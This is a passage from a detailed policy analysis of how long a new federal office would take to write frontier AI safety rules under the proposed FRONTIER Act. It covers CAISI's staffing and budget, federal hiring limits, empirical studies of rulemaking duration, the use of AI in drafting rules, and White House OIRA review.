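Inheriting existing rules probably saved the CFPB and the TSA more time than anything else. Both agencies could enforce those rules on their first day of full powers because the rules already bound the companies concerned. No federal agency has safety rules for frontier models that a new regulator could inherit. The closest is a September 2024 proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have required developers to report on their largest training runs and safety tests but never became final. A new office could borrow wording from that proposal, or from California's frontier-safety law, which already requires large developers to publish frameworks on similar subjects. Borrowing would shorten the drafting, but the rule would create a new federal obligation and would still have to go through notice and comment.

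Its funding would be much less certain. The July text of the FRONTIER Act authorises none, and even if a later version did, the office would have to wait for an appropriation. When Congress has not agreed on a budget, it usually passes a stopgap bill that extends the previous year's funding and bars new activities. An office created during one of these periods might have to rely on whatever money the Secretary of Commerce could lawfully move from elsewhere in the department. The Federal Reserve arrangement avoided these problems. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar source of funding, such as a fee on large developers that covered the office's full cost, but it would have to design the fee so that collection could begin before the rules were due.

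A crisis is more plausible. Congress may well pass a frontier AI law in response to a serious incident, which would put officials under pressure to act. Judging by the TSA's training rule, that pressure might fade, and the most complicated rules tend to come last. Much of the CFPB's momentum came from a deadline. If the bureau had missed the date for its mortgage rule, rigid statutory requirements would have taken effect instead, so lenders had a reason to want the rule finished.

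The July text gives the office only the ordinary exemptions in section 553. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders would each cover a particular model. The bill has no equivalent of the TSA's power to issue a general regulation immediately, so Congress would have to add one. Developers would probably resist it, since "immediately necessary for security" could cover almost any AI rule that an administration wanted quickly.

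### The state of CAISI

The most obvious way to fill these gaps would be to build the office around CAISI, which has the government's best-known team for testing frontier models, but in 2026 it has been in poor condition for the job.

It had trouble keeping a leader. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. During his onboarding, the department replaced him with Chris Fall (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), who had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 20. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk, and was still doing both jobs in November. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, also left over the summer.

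The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If each employee cost $250,000 with benefits and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or travel. The CFPB received almost twice the center's annual budget in its first transfer from the Federal Reserve, three weeks after it was created.

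The center's place in the government has also become unclear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the Commerce Department's chain of command and have them report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. By November the administration had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff had instructions to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

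Critics told the Associated Press that the move could politicise the center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. The move looks mostly unhelpful for rulemaking. It might make it easier to agree on a draft and get it through review, but the July bill would require the Under Secretary to issue the rules. If the most senior evaluators worked for the White House, the Under Secretary would have to borrow them back or hire others.

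On June 26 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. CAISI had stopped by November. An agency that relies on technical data for a rule generally has to let the public see and criticise the data. If the government's tests stay secret, the new office may have to run new ones or base its proposal on evidence from the developers.

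CAISI's staff have run dozens of evaluations and know the developers, which a new office would take a long time to match. But testing a model and writing a regulation are different skills. CAISI has never issued a binding rule, and NIST mostly writes voluntary standards. The Commerce staff who regularly write rules for technology companies work at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and they would still have to keep up with their work on export controls.

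### Hiring AI specialists

The government struggles to hire people who understand frontier models. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Ethics rules also generally bar federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. Many of the best candidates hold shares in the companies they would regulate, and shares in a private company can be difficult to sell.

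Job security used to be part of the compensation, but it has weakened. A 2025 commentary in Lawfare argued that NIST would struggle to carry out its growing duties with fewer staff. It described the cuts at the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, as less surprising because the institute had grown out of the Biden administration's approach to AI. One administration created the institute, the next reorganised it, and two directors left within three months, so researchers might reasonably doubt that a new office would last.

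Congress and the agencies can get around some of these problems. Congress could restore the higher pay for technical experts that the June draft allowed. Agencies can borrow employees from other agencies, as the Treasury did when it set up the CFPB, and bring in people from universities and some non-profit organisations on temporary assignments. Borrowed staff can start within weeks, but they may leave before the comment period ends, so the people who defend a rule in court may have had no part in writing it.

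Ordinary recruitment would be too slow for the July bill. Federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, and the office advertised its first jobs the next day, the new employees would arrive around June 10. Three sets of final rules would be due 11 weeks later, and a 30-day comment period would take up more than a third of that time. The office would have to publish its proposals before most of its staff had started, so lawyers and engineers on loan from other parts of the government would write them.

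Congress could make the deadline more realistic by starting the 180 days on the date the head takes office. A slow confirmation would then not use up the office's time, but an administration that disliked the law could postpone every rule by leaving the post empty. Dodd-Frank avoided this problem by requiring the Treasury to set a start date within a fixed window, whether or not the bureau had a director. An AI bill could do the same and give the Secretary of Commerce full power to write the rules until the head takes office, including the kind of new rules that the Treasury Secretary could not issue in 2011.

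## Proposing a rule, taking comments and finishing it

Once a new regulator has a head, staff and money, it still has to turn the statute's general language into a rule, and most of that work usually happens before the public sees a draft. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took an average of just under four years to propose each of 90 rules on toxic air pollution, and then about a year and a half to finish it. Other researchers put the usual time for a federal rule at anywhere from about a year to nearly eight years. The estimates vary mainly because researchers started counting at different points and studied different kinds of rules.

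### Gathering the evidence

Agency staff first decide whether a problem needs a rule. They collect information, sketch options and submit a paper to senior managers. The project officially begins only when the managers approve it, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). Officials told GAO that this early work has no set length and sometimes takes up a major part of the total time. A frontier AI office could skip some of it, because the FRONTIER Act would order the office to write three sets of rules and would list many of the topics.

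The office would still need evidence. For the air rules, Congress told the EPA to base each limit on what the best-performing plants in an industry achieved, so staff had to learn how the plants worked and what better controls would cost. They began by reading published research and hiring contractors, who wrote more than 20 background studies for the average rule. They then contacted the companies, averaging 86 formal exchanges per rule, such as requests for technical data, and another 84 letters, calls and meetings. Public-interest groups contacted the agency less than once per rule on average.

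The EPA relied on the companies because they knew their own processes best. Frontier developers similarly hold most of the detailed information about how they train models, what their safety tests show and which safeguards fail. A new office could not write minimum requirements for safety frameworks without asking them.

An agency can also publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking to put questions to the public before it drafts a rule. Economically significant rules, the costliest class, took 4.4 years on average when agencies did this, about twice as long as when they did not, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016). The notice may only be a sign that a rule is unusually complicated or contentious, rather than the cause of the delay, as the law professor Dan Farber points out in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*. An office with 180 days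 would almost certainly skip this step and meet developers and safety groups privately.

### Why the proposal has to be nearly finished

Courts have made it risky for an agency to publish a rough idea and improve it with the public's help, although section 553 seems to allow this. Judges reason that people cannot comment usefully on something they have not seen. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an EPA rule on pollution monitoring because the agency had reversed its position after the comment period. An agency that runs an experiment late in the process may also need another round of comments, because it has to disclose the studies it relies on.

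An agency therefore has good reason to run its tests, choose between its options and hear the likely objections before it publishes anything. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) describes asking his law students to imagine leading the team that drafts the proposal for a major rule. They quickly conclude that the job will take thousands of hours and that the document will probably run to hundreds of pages.

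The law on private contacts has the same effect. Before a proposal appears, officials generally do not have to put their conversations with outsiders on the public record, but afterwards those working on the rule should avoid such conversations or disclose them. Companies and officials can therefore bargain more freely before the proposal, and officials who expect a lawsuit want to know what the company's lawyers will argue. These early talks make rules safer in court, but they favour whoever has the staff to take part. AI safety groups might do better than the environmental groups did, since they would have only a few rules to track.

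A new model could make a proposed AI rule out of date during the comment period, for example by scoring full marks on the test that the office wanted developers to run. The office could reduce this risk by proposing several tests and asking for comments on each, because the public could then foresee that the office might adopt any of them. It could also set criteria for the tests developers must use, instead of naming a specific test. Either approach would require more thought before the office published the proposal.

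### Comments and revision

The comment period is fairly short. It typically lasted 60 to 90 days for the air rules, and the EPA received about 43 comments per rule. Regulated companies and their representatives sent 81% of them, and public-interest groups sent 4%.

Answering the comments took much longer. Contractors typically sorted them by issue and drafted replies, in reports that often ran to more than 100 pages. The average rule raised 22 significant issues, and the EPA changed the rule on 13 of them. More than four-fifths of the changes weakened the rule in some way. Wagner and colleagues could not tell how much the changes mattered, although fewer than a fifth concerned only paperwork or extra time to comply.

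Agencies did not always respond to comments in such detail. In 1959 the National Park Service, part of the Interior Department, responded to the public's views with a single sentence saying it had considered all the relevant matters presented. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on its limits for signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. Yackee and Yackee, who give both examples in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), found that the average Park Service final rule grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 words in the following 15 years. They think the longer explanations may have made officials easier to hold to account.

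The number of comments is a poor guide to the work involved. An Interior official told the Yackees that the department had received more than 600,000 comments on its proposal to list the polar bear as a protected species, but only a small share were substantive and original. A frontier AI rule could attract thousands of campaign letters as well as long technical submissions from a few developers, whose lawyers would look for points the office might fail to answer. The technical submissions would probably account for most of the work.

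In a sample that the Cato Institute examined, agencies took just under 17 days on average to publish a rule after the White House had approved it, and the EPA took about 46. The EPA later revised 70% of its air rules at least once, and it revised those rules four times on average.

### What the duration studies measured

Researchers generally measure the time to publication of the final rule. Many count from the proposal, because the Federal Register gives its exact date. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee have counted from the proposal in several studies. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all the active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. The law professor Cary Coglianese, reviewing the article for Jotwell, gives the sample as 14,495 rules begun from 1988 onwards. He also cites Anne Joseph O'Connell's close study of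 ten agencies, which found that nine of them took less than two years on average.

The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency, noting it takes "remarkably little time"* summarises a book chapter in which the Yackees later calculated figures for individual agencies. The median time from proposal to publication was three months at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and 24 months at the Food and Drug Administration. Across all agencies, about one rule in ten took more than three years.

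Other researchers start with the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules that agencies are working on. The Cato Institute used it to time 361 major rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants agencies to move faster, also used it for *Unsafe Delays* (2016). *Unsafe Delays* found that economically significant rules finished in 2015 had taken 3.4 years on average, the longest for any year in its data, which go back to 1996.

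The longest times come from studies that count from when an agency began work on a rule. Wagner and colleagues counted from the date of the first substantive document in the EPA's file on each rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, sometimes asks the public for information long before it proposes a standard. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) counts from that request, or from the rule's first appearance on the agenda if there was no request. By that measure, OSHA's 58 significant standards took between 15 months and 19 years.

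| Study | Rules | Clock starts | Time to the published final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee, 2010 | 14,495, all rule-writing agencies | Proposal | Most well within 2 years |
| Yackees' later chapter, in The Regulatory Review | All agencies, from 1987 | Proposal | Median 12 months, mean 18 months |
| Yackee and Yackee, 2012 | 2,718 Interior Department rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal | After 1975, about 65% within 1 year and 90% within 2 |
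| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First agenda listing | Median 401 days |
| Public Citizen, 2016 | Economically significant rules | First agenda listing | Mean 2.4 years, or 4.4 with an advance notice |
| GAO, 2009 | 16 rules at four agencies | Start of the project, which varies by agency | Mean about 4 years |
| Wagner and colleagues, 2011 | 90 EPA air-toxics rules | First substantive document on file | Mean about 5.5 years, with 1.5 after the proposal |
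| GAO, 2012 | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | Mean 93 months, with 39 after the proposal |

In 1992, Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong studied 150 EPA rules to find out what lengthens a rulemaking. According to Coglianese, they found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took.

The average time from proposal to final rule is 18 months, both for all agencies and for the EPA's air rules. OSHA averages more than three years, but its statute requires a public hearing if anyone asks for one, and courts apply an unusually strict test to its standards. Apart from OSHA, the studies differ mostly on how long agencies work before they publish a proposal.

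### The washing-machine rule

In 2016 Representative Tim Walberg of Michigan complained that an energy-efficiency standard for washing machines, which the Clinton administration finished eight days before it left office, had taken only about three months from start to finish. Tanglis (2016), in *Shining a Light on the "Midnight Rule" Boogeyman*, a report for Public Citizen, answered that it had taken more than six years.

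Both men were describing the same Department of Energy rule. The department published an advance notice on November 14, 1994 and took comments until April 1995. It held public workshops in 1996, 1997 and 1998 on design options and how to analyse them, then asked for comments on a plan to survey consumers. It published the proposed rule on October 5, 2000 and the final rule on January 12, 2001.

The rule took 99 days from the proposal and 2,251 days from the advance notice. The stage that Walberg described took about 4% of the longer period. The American Action Forum's *On Midnight Regulation* (2016) supports the critics' point that the last stage was unusually fast, citing the department's statement that it had received and processed the comments within 63 days of the proposal. The group adds that few significant rules, apart from those that only transfer money, finish in under 100 days outside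 the last months of a presidency.

If an AI office matched those 99 days, it would have to publish its proposals by day 81 to meet the FRONTIER Act's deadline. That would leave less than three months to hire staff, gather evidence, write the drafts and get them through White House review. The Department of Energy spent nearly six years preparing a rule about washing machines.

### Other reasons the answers differ

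The Unified Agenda is an unreliable guide to when work on a rule began. About a quarter of the proposed rules in one sample had no earlier agenda entry as a proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda*. The Cato Institute counted 22 rules that were final before they were ever listed, and excluding them raises its median from 401 days to 440. The effect is much larger at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where the American Action Forum puts the average at 197 days, or 376 days without the 18 rules that the bureau published before listing them. Those 18 may well include the old rules that the bureau republished in its own name in 2011, which needed little new work.

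In his report on late-term rules, Tanglis instead assumed that work began three months before a rule's first listing, and he left out the few rules whose calculated length was then zero or less. He also treated every agenda as if it came out on April 1 or October 1. The American Action Forum objected that agendas often appear later, as the spring 2013 edition did in July, so his method adds months to some rules. The objection seems fair, but it cannot explain a gap of several years.

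Estimates of how long rulemaking takes depend on which rules are counted. The Cato Institute's sample of 361 rules includes many from the agency that runs Medicare, which took a median of just over a year per rule. Much of that agency's work is updating payment rates regularly, and it can start each update from the previous year's text. The EPA's air office typically needed two and a half years for a significant rule. The Cato sample has only four OSHA rules, which took a decade on average.

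Averages also depend on how one treats the slowest rules. Suppose an agency finishes five rules in 6, 9, 12, 15 and 120 months. The median is 12 months, but the mean is more than 32. Rulemaking times are skewed in much the same way, because they can't fall below zero but a few rules take ten years or more. The median is the better guide to an ordinary rule, but anyone worried about a fight should look at the slowest cases.

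Most of the studies also leave out rules that never became final. The Yackees excluded withdrawn proposals from their timings, and the Interior Department failed to finish about 12% of what it proposed after 1975. GAO's average for OSHA leaves out a silica dust standard that was still unfinished, although staff had been working on it since 1997. OSHA finished it in 2016. A count of finished rules would also omit the September 2024 proposal that would have required AI developers to report on their largest training runs.

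Who is in charge of a rule may affect whether it gets finished. Liu (2024), in *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies*, combined officials' career histories with rulemakings from 1999 to 2023. Officials who had never worked outside the government could expect to finish a little over 70% of the rules they proposed, compared with 80% to 90% for those with the most outside experience. Time spent inside government made no such difference. Liu does not claim that outside experience caused the difference, since managers may give certain people the easier rules, but the result is mildly encouraging for an AI office that would have to recruit from industry and universities.

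### The argument over ossification

Many law professors believe that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements to notice and comment that it has become slow and costly, a problem they call ossification. The law professor Thomas McGarity made this argument in an influential 1992 article, and others have used it to call for big changes, including an end to court review of rules.

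The Yackees tested whether rulemaking had ossified by comparing Interior Department rules proposed before 1976 with later ones. The department proposed about 50% more rules a year in the later period and finished almost the same share of them. But it finished only about 40% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, down from about 80% before 1976. As a rough test, the Yackees suggested that rulemaking is ossified if most rules take more than two years. The department's rulemaking was not ossified by that test, and they judged the evidence for a serious or widespread problem to be fairly weak.

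Pierce replied that the Yackees had misunderstood the claim, partly because its supporters, including himself, had often stated it too broadly. He said ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the 100 or so economically significant rules that agencies issue each year, and that agencies can still finish minor rules quickly. He also objected that the Yackees had not counted the time before a rule was proposed. Applying the EPA's ratio of four years before the proposal to one and a half after it, he estimated that most of the Interior rules had taken six to eight years in total.

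That estimate is hard to accept. The ratio comes from some of the most technical rules in government, and there is no reason to think the Park Service spends years preparing an ordinary rule about signs. Pierce also applied it to rules that took two years after the proposal, although most of the Interior rules took less than one. Even with the EPA's ratio, a rule that took one year after the proposal would take about three years and eight months in total. His argument about which rules matter is stronger. He also described the slowdown at Interior as relatively small, although a fall from 80% to 40% in the share of rules finished within 200 days would have supported his case.

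The Yackees had acknowledged most of these weaknesses themselves. They could not measure the work agencies did before proposing a rule, and they wrote that ossification might be worse than they suggested if agencies were spending more time on that work than before. They accepted that Interior might be the wrong department to study and that they had not separated important rules from minor ones. They also could not know how many rules the department would have issued if the procedure had been less demanding.

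The Cato Institute's sample partly provides the study Pierce wanted, because it covers only major rules. Nearly half of them took less than a year, but about one in nine took more than five. The typical major rule is therefore not ossified, though a minority, mostly from a few agencies, probably are. It is less clear that procedure causes the delays. Farber lists technical difficulty, legal requirements and politics as possible causes, but knows of no hard evidence on how much each matters. Formal White House review, which he could measure, took up only 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules.

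The reason the EPA took four years to propose its air rules matters for an AI law, because Congress can waive procedures but a regulator would still have to understand a difficult subject. If the EPA needed the time mainly to understand 100 industries, an exemption from public comment would have saved little time. But if it spent much of the time preparing for lawsuits, Congress could save more time by limiting court review.

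### The closest match for a frontier AI rule

The Interior sample is the least useful guide, since it contains many routine rules and none on a subject as new as AI. OSHA's record probably overstates the time needed, because the FRONTIER Act would use the ordinary section 553 procedure without OSHA's hearings.

The EPA's air-toxics rules look like the best match for the harder FRONTIER Act assignments, the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licences for verifiers. In both cases a technical agency has to write detailed requirements for companies that hold most of the relevant information and can afford good lawyers. Congress also set deadlines for the EPA. But the EPA had to write more than 100 of these rules in less than a decade, so some of the four years before a proposal may have been spent waiting, while the AI office would have only three sets of rules to write. On the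 other hand, there is no agreed way to measure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", whereas engineers already knew how to measure chimney emissions.

The rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act and the Affordable Care Act, both signed in 2010, are a better guide to how fast an agency can work when the White House is in a hurry. The Cato Institute counted 61 major final rules under the two laws between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012. That is quick for major rules under new statutes, but the count leaves out rules under the same laws that took longer to finish.

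Defining a substantial change to a model is a smaller job and could resemble an ordinary rule, which takes about a year after the proposal. Without special pressure, it seems reasonable to expect the other two sets to take 18 months after the proposal. The time before the proposal is much harder to guess. Four years is probably too long for an office with so few rules to write, but the 81 days that the washing-machine comparison allows would be extraordinarily fast.

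### Writing rules with AI

The Trump administration has tried to use AI to speed up drafting. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had built a tool to pick out federal regulations for repeal. The housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already used it. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations, and that officials wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

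A language model can shorten some of the work. It can turn decisions into regulatory text and a draft preamble, and check the draft against the statute, which might have caught the FRONTIER Act's reference to a subsection that does not exist. It can also group thousands of comments by issue, find the few that raise something new and draft replies for a lawyer to correct. The EPA paid contractors to do much of this. The agency took about 18 months to finish an air rule after proposing it, and the comment period usually took only two or three of those months, so there is a good deal of time to save.

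Other parts would take as long as before. The public would still need time to read the proposal, and companies would still need time to answer requests for data. Officials would still have to choose between options and persuade the White House and other departments to agree. A faster first draft would not have helped much with the EPA's 170 exchanges with industry over the average air rule, because the agency was using them to find out what the rule should contain.

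AI could also add to the work. Campaigners can now have a model write 100,000 different letters, which are harder for software to recognise as one campaign than copies of the same letter. Developers could use their own models to produce longer and more detailed objections, and the office would have to answer every significant point.

A court would probably care more about the reasons in the final rule than about whether staff or an AI model drafted them. But an agency has to consider the comments, and a reply that misstated an objection or cited a study that does not exist would give a challenger an easy argument. An AI regulator would have another problem because the best drafting tools come from the companies it would regulate. If it used one developer's model to summarise another developer's comments, the second company would surely complain. The office could avoid this by running a model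 with downloadable weights on its own computers, but the strongest of those are Chinese, which would raise other objections.

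## White House review and other required analyses

Before publishing an important draft rule, a new AI office would have to send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It would have to send the final version there too, after the public had commented. Reviews have recently taken about two and a half months each, and many take far longer. Other laws require separate analyses or approvals, but most would add little delay to a rule that applied to only a few very large companies.

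### What happens during a review

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, sets out the process for White House review. It covers "significant" rules, which include those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. Almost any rule from a new AI regulator would raise novel issues, so even one with an economic effect below $100 million would probably need review.

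The agency submits the draft to OIRA with an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule is economically significant, the agency must also compare it with the alternatives. OIRA's staff read the documents and send them to other interested departments and White House offices. For an AI rule, these would surely include the Treasury, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, who all have tasks under the June 2026 executive order. The agency then negotiates changes with the reviewers. Companies and advocacy groups can also ask OIRA for meetings, so a developer that failed to persuade the agency could try again at the White House.

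Most drafts change during review. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists 450 reviews that ended in 2025. OIRA cleared 325 of the rules with changes and returned none for reconsideration, but agencies withdrew 86. Some of those withdrawals probably resulted from the change of president that January, though an agency may also withdraw a draft when it learns that OIRA will not clear it.

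The second review can reopen arguments that seemed settled in the first, because the officials may have changed and the comments may have given the rule's opponents new evidence.

### The 90-day limit

The executive order gives OIRA 90 days for each review. The budget director can extend this once, by up to 30 days, and the agency head can request an extension with no stated limit. If OIRA suggests requesting one, an agency head who answers to the president will find it hard to refuse. Companies and advocacy groups cannot enforce the deadline in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

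The White House review period starts only when the agency formally submits the draft. Agencies often share drafts informally before then, and the official figures leave out that time. This practice had become more common by 2013, according to *CPR Scholars*, a Center for Progressive Reform response criticizing proposals to speed up the process.

Those proposals came from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, and drew on a study by Curtis Copeland. The Conference's *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013) puts the average review at 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Senior agency employees blamed factors including White House reluctance to issue costly or controversial rules in an election year and slower responses from other departments. Some also thought OIRA had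 too few staff.

The 140-day average makes OIRA look slower than it was by then, because it covers only completed reviews and so rises when OIRA clears old cases. Of the rules agencies submitted between September 2012 and February 2013, only 10% took more than six months to review.

In March 2014, OIRA had held 14 rules for more than two years, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014). It had held one of them, an EPA proposal to require companies to report on nanoscale materials, for more than three years, and the EPA did not publish a proposal until April 2015. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, since the EPA was asking companies for information about a new technology and had not proposed to restrict it.

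### How long reviews take now

*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey from a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that OIRA completed 449 reviews in 2025, including 98 of economically significant rules. It puts the typical review at roughly two and a half months.

OIRA also publishes a list of its pending reviews. Its *Executive Order Review Search Results* showed 173 around October 22, 2026. OIRA had held 39 of them, more than a fifth, past the 90-day limit, including two for more than a year. By late November the list had grown to 181. These snapshots exaggerate the typical delay because slow reviews are more likely to appear in them than quick ones.

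A deadline from Congress does not guarantee a quick review. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' (OIRA) *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a more detailed list from September 8, marks which rules have statutory deadlines. One is the Federal Aviation Administration's rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight, which reached OIRA on July 10 and was still there on October 22, 104 days later. Another, a rule on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, arrived on August 27 and left the list within eight weeks.

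The closest existing equivalent to an AI incident-reporting rule is one that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Congress ordered it in March 2022, and it reached OIRA four and a half years later, on October 1, 2026, so even a slow review would be a small part of the total time. For an office with a 180-day deadline, two reviews of ordinary length would use up most of the time available.

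### Independent agencies

Until 2025, Congress could have avoided OIRA review by making the AI regulator an independent agency, usually a commission whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. Executive Order 12866 originally exempted such agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14215 ended independent agencies' exemption from White House review of their rules (Federal Register, 2025). These agencies must now submit their significant proposed and final rules for review before publication. The Federal Reserve remains exempt for monetary policy, but not for its supervision of banks. The order also allows the budget director to stop an independent agency from spending money on particular activities, where the law permits, and makes the legal views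 of the president and the attorney general binding on the agency's staff.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience gives a rough measure of the effect. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) lists 20 completed reviews of the commission's rules, which took from 11 to 211 days. They averaged 63 days, with a median of about 50. The tracker reports an average of 70 days, but that seems to include four unfinished reviews, one of which had lasted 358 days. The commission's annual fee rule spent 22 days in review as a proposal and 20 as a final rule, six weeks in total.

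The 211-day review was for a proposed framework for fusion machines, the newest technology on the list. A 43-day government shutdown during the review may explain some of the delay. The faster reviews may not be a good guide either, because many of those rules came from an overhaul the president ordered. An AI rule that the White House wanted could probably be reviewed as quickly, but one that Congress imposed on a reluctant president might not.

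The Supreme Court removed the other main support for agency independence on June 29, 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired at will. The ruling probably reaches most commissions that issue binding regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history, which a new AI agency would not share.

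Although the case was not about OIRA, a commissioner who refused to send it a rule for review could now be fired, so making an agency independent no longer speeds up its rulemaking much. It may not have helped much before, either, since the SEC was still exempt from review when it fell behind on its Dodd-Frank deadlines. Congress can still set a quorum for a commission or require a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service points out, but either would tend to slow it down. The FRONTIER Act's regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, which has always been subject to review.

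### Ten repeals for each new rule

Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed on January 31, 2025, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. It also limits the total cost of new rules. Owens of Americans for Prosperity, which supports the policy, writes in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* that two independent agencies cut regulatory costs by $4.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

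A new AI agency would have no rules to repeal. Read literally, the repeal requirement could demand 30 repeals for the FRONTIER Act's three sets of regulations before the office had issued anything. An office inside the Commerce Department could use repeals from elsewhere in the department, which regulates fisheries, exports and patents. A separate commission would have to obtain credits from another agency or ask the budget director for an exemption, and the White House could use either process to delay it.

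The requirement probably would not seriously hinder a rule that Congress has ordered, because it applies only as far as the law permits and could not excuse the office from a statutory duty. It also exempts rules on national security functions, and an administration that wanted to regulate AI could argue that rules about weapons and cyberattacks qualify. An October 2025 memo gives repeals faster review, according to Regulation Writers' *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025), but this would not help a rule that created new duties for developers.

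### Other analyses and approvals

Four more requirements can delay a rule. The last column assumes a general regulation that makes a few very large AI developers file reports.

| Requirement | Trigger | Typical time | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost-benefit analysis | Annual effect of $100 million or more | Several months, mostly during drafting | Probably |
| Paperwork Reduction Act approval | The same questions to ten or more people or companies | Up to 60 days after the final rule, or six to nine months for a separate form | Yes |
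| Small-business analysis | A significant effect on a substantial number of small entities | Days for a certificate, months for a full analysis | A certificate should be enough |
| Small-business panel | Rules from three named agencies that need a small-business analysis | 60 days, plus preparation | No |

#### Costs and benefits

Ten developers that each spent $10 million a year on compliance would reach the threshold of a $100 million annual effect. Benefits count too, so an office that justified its rule as protection against a catastrophe would struggle to argue that the rule fell below the threshold. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act also requires a written statement if companies would have to spend roughly $190 million or more in a single year, but an agency can normally include it in the same analysis.

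The costs of a reporting rule are fairly easy to estimate by asking developers. The benefits are much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much the rule would reduce the risk. Agencies with similar problems, such as the Department of Homeland Security, have used break-even analysis, which calculates how effective a rule must be to justify its cost. A rule that cost $100 million a year would break even if it reduced the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. This method avoids a false estimate of the benefits, but officials must still judge whether the rule would reduce the risk that much, and OIRA could easily disagree.

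#### Reporting duties

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get OIRA's approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions, whether in a voluntary survey or a compulsory report. Fewer than ten companies may meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer, so the office might seem exempt from this requirement.

The office would need OMB approval if it put the reporting duty in an ordinary rule. OMB's regulations treat any reporting requirement in a rule of general applicability as covering at least ten respondents, however many companies it reaches at first. The exception for fewer than ten respondents is useful for requests to named companies. The office could send identical questions to nine developers within 12 months without approval, but it would need approval before sending them to a tenth.

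OIRA's approval of a reporting duty in a proposed rule mostly happens at the same time as the ordinary rulemaking steps. The agency sends its forms to OIRA by the day it publishes the proposal and takes public comments on both together. OIRA then has up to 60 days after the final rule is published to decide. A major rule can't take effect for 60 days anyway, so the approval might add no delay if the agency submitted its forms on time.

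Approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act usually takes six to nine months for a form that is not part of a rulemaking. The office could miss the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for its two confidential reporting channels if it set them up outside a rulemaking. The Paperwork Reduction Act allows emergency approval when the usual process would cause an agency to miss a statutory deadline, but that approval lasts no more than 180 days.

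An agency that skipped the approval would have trouble enforcing the duty, because the act protects people from penalties for ignoring an unapproved request. Courts have held, mostly in tax cases, that this protection does not excuse people from duties that a statute itself imposes.

#### Small businesses

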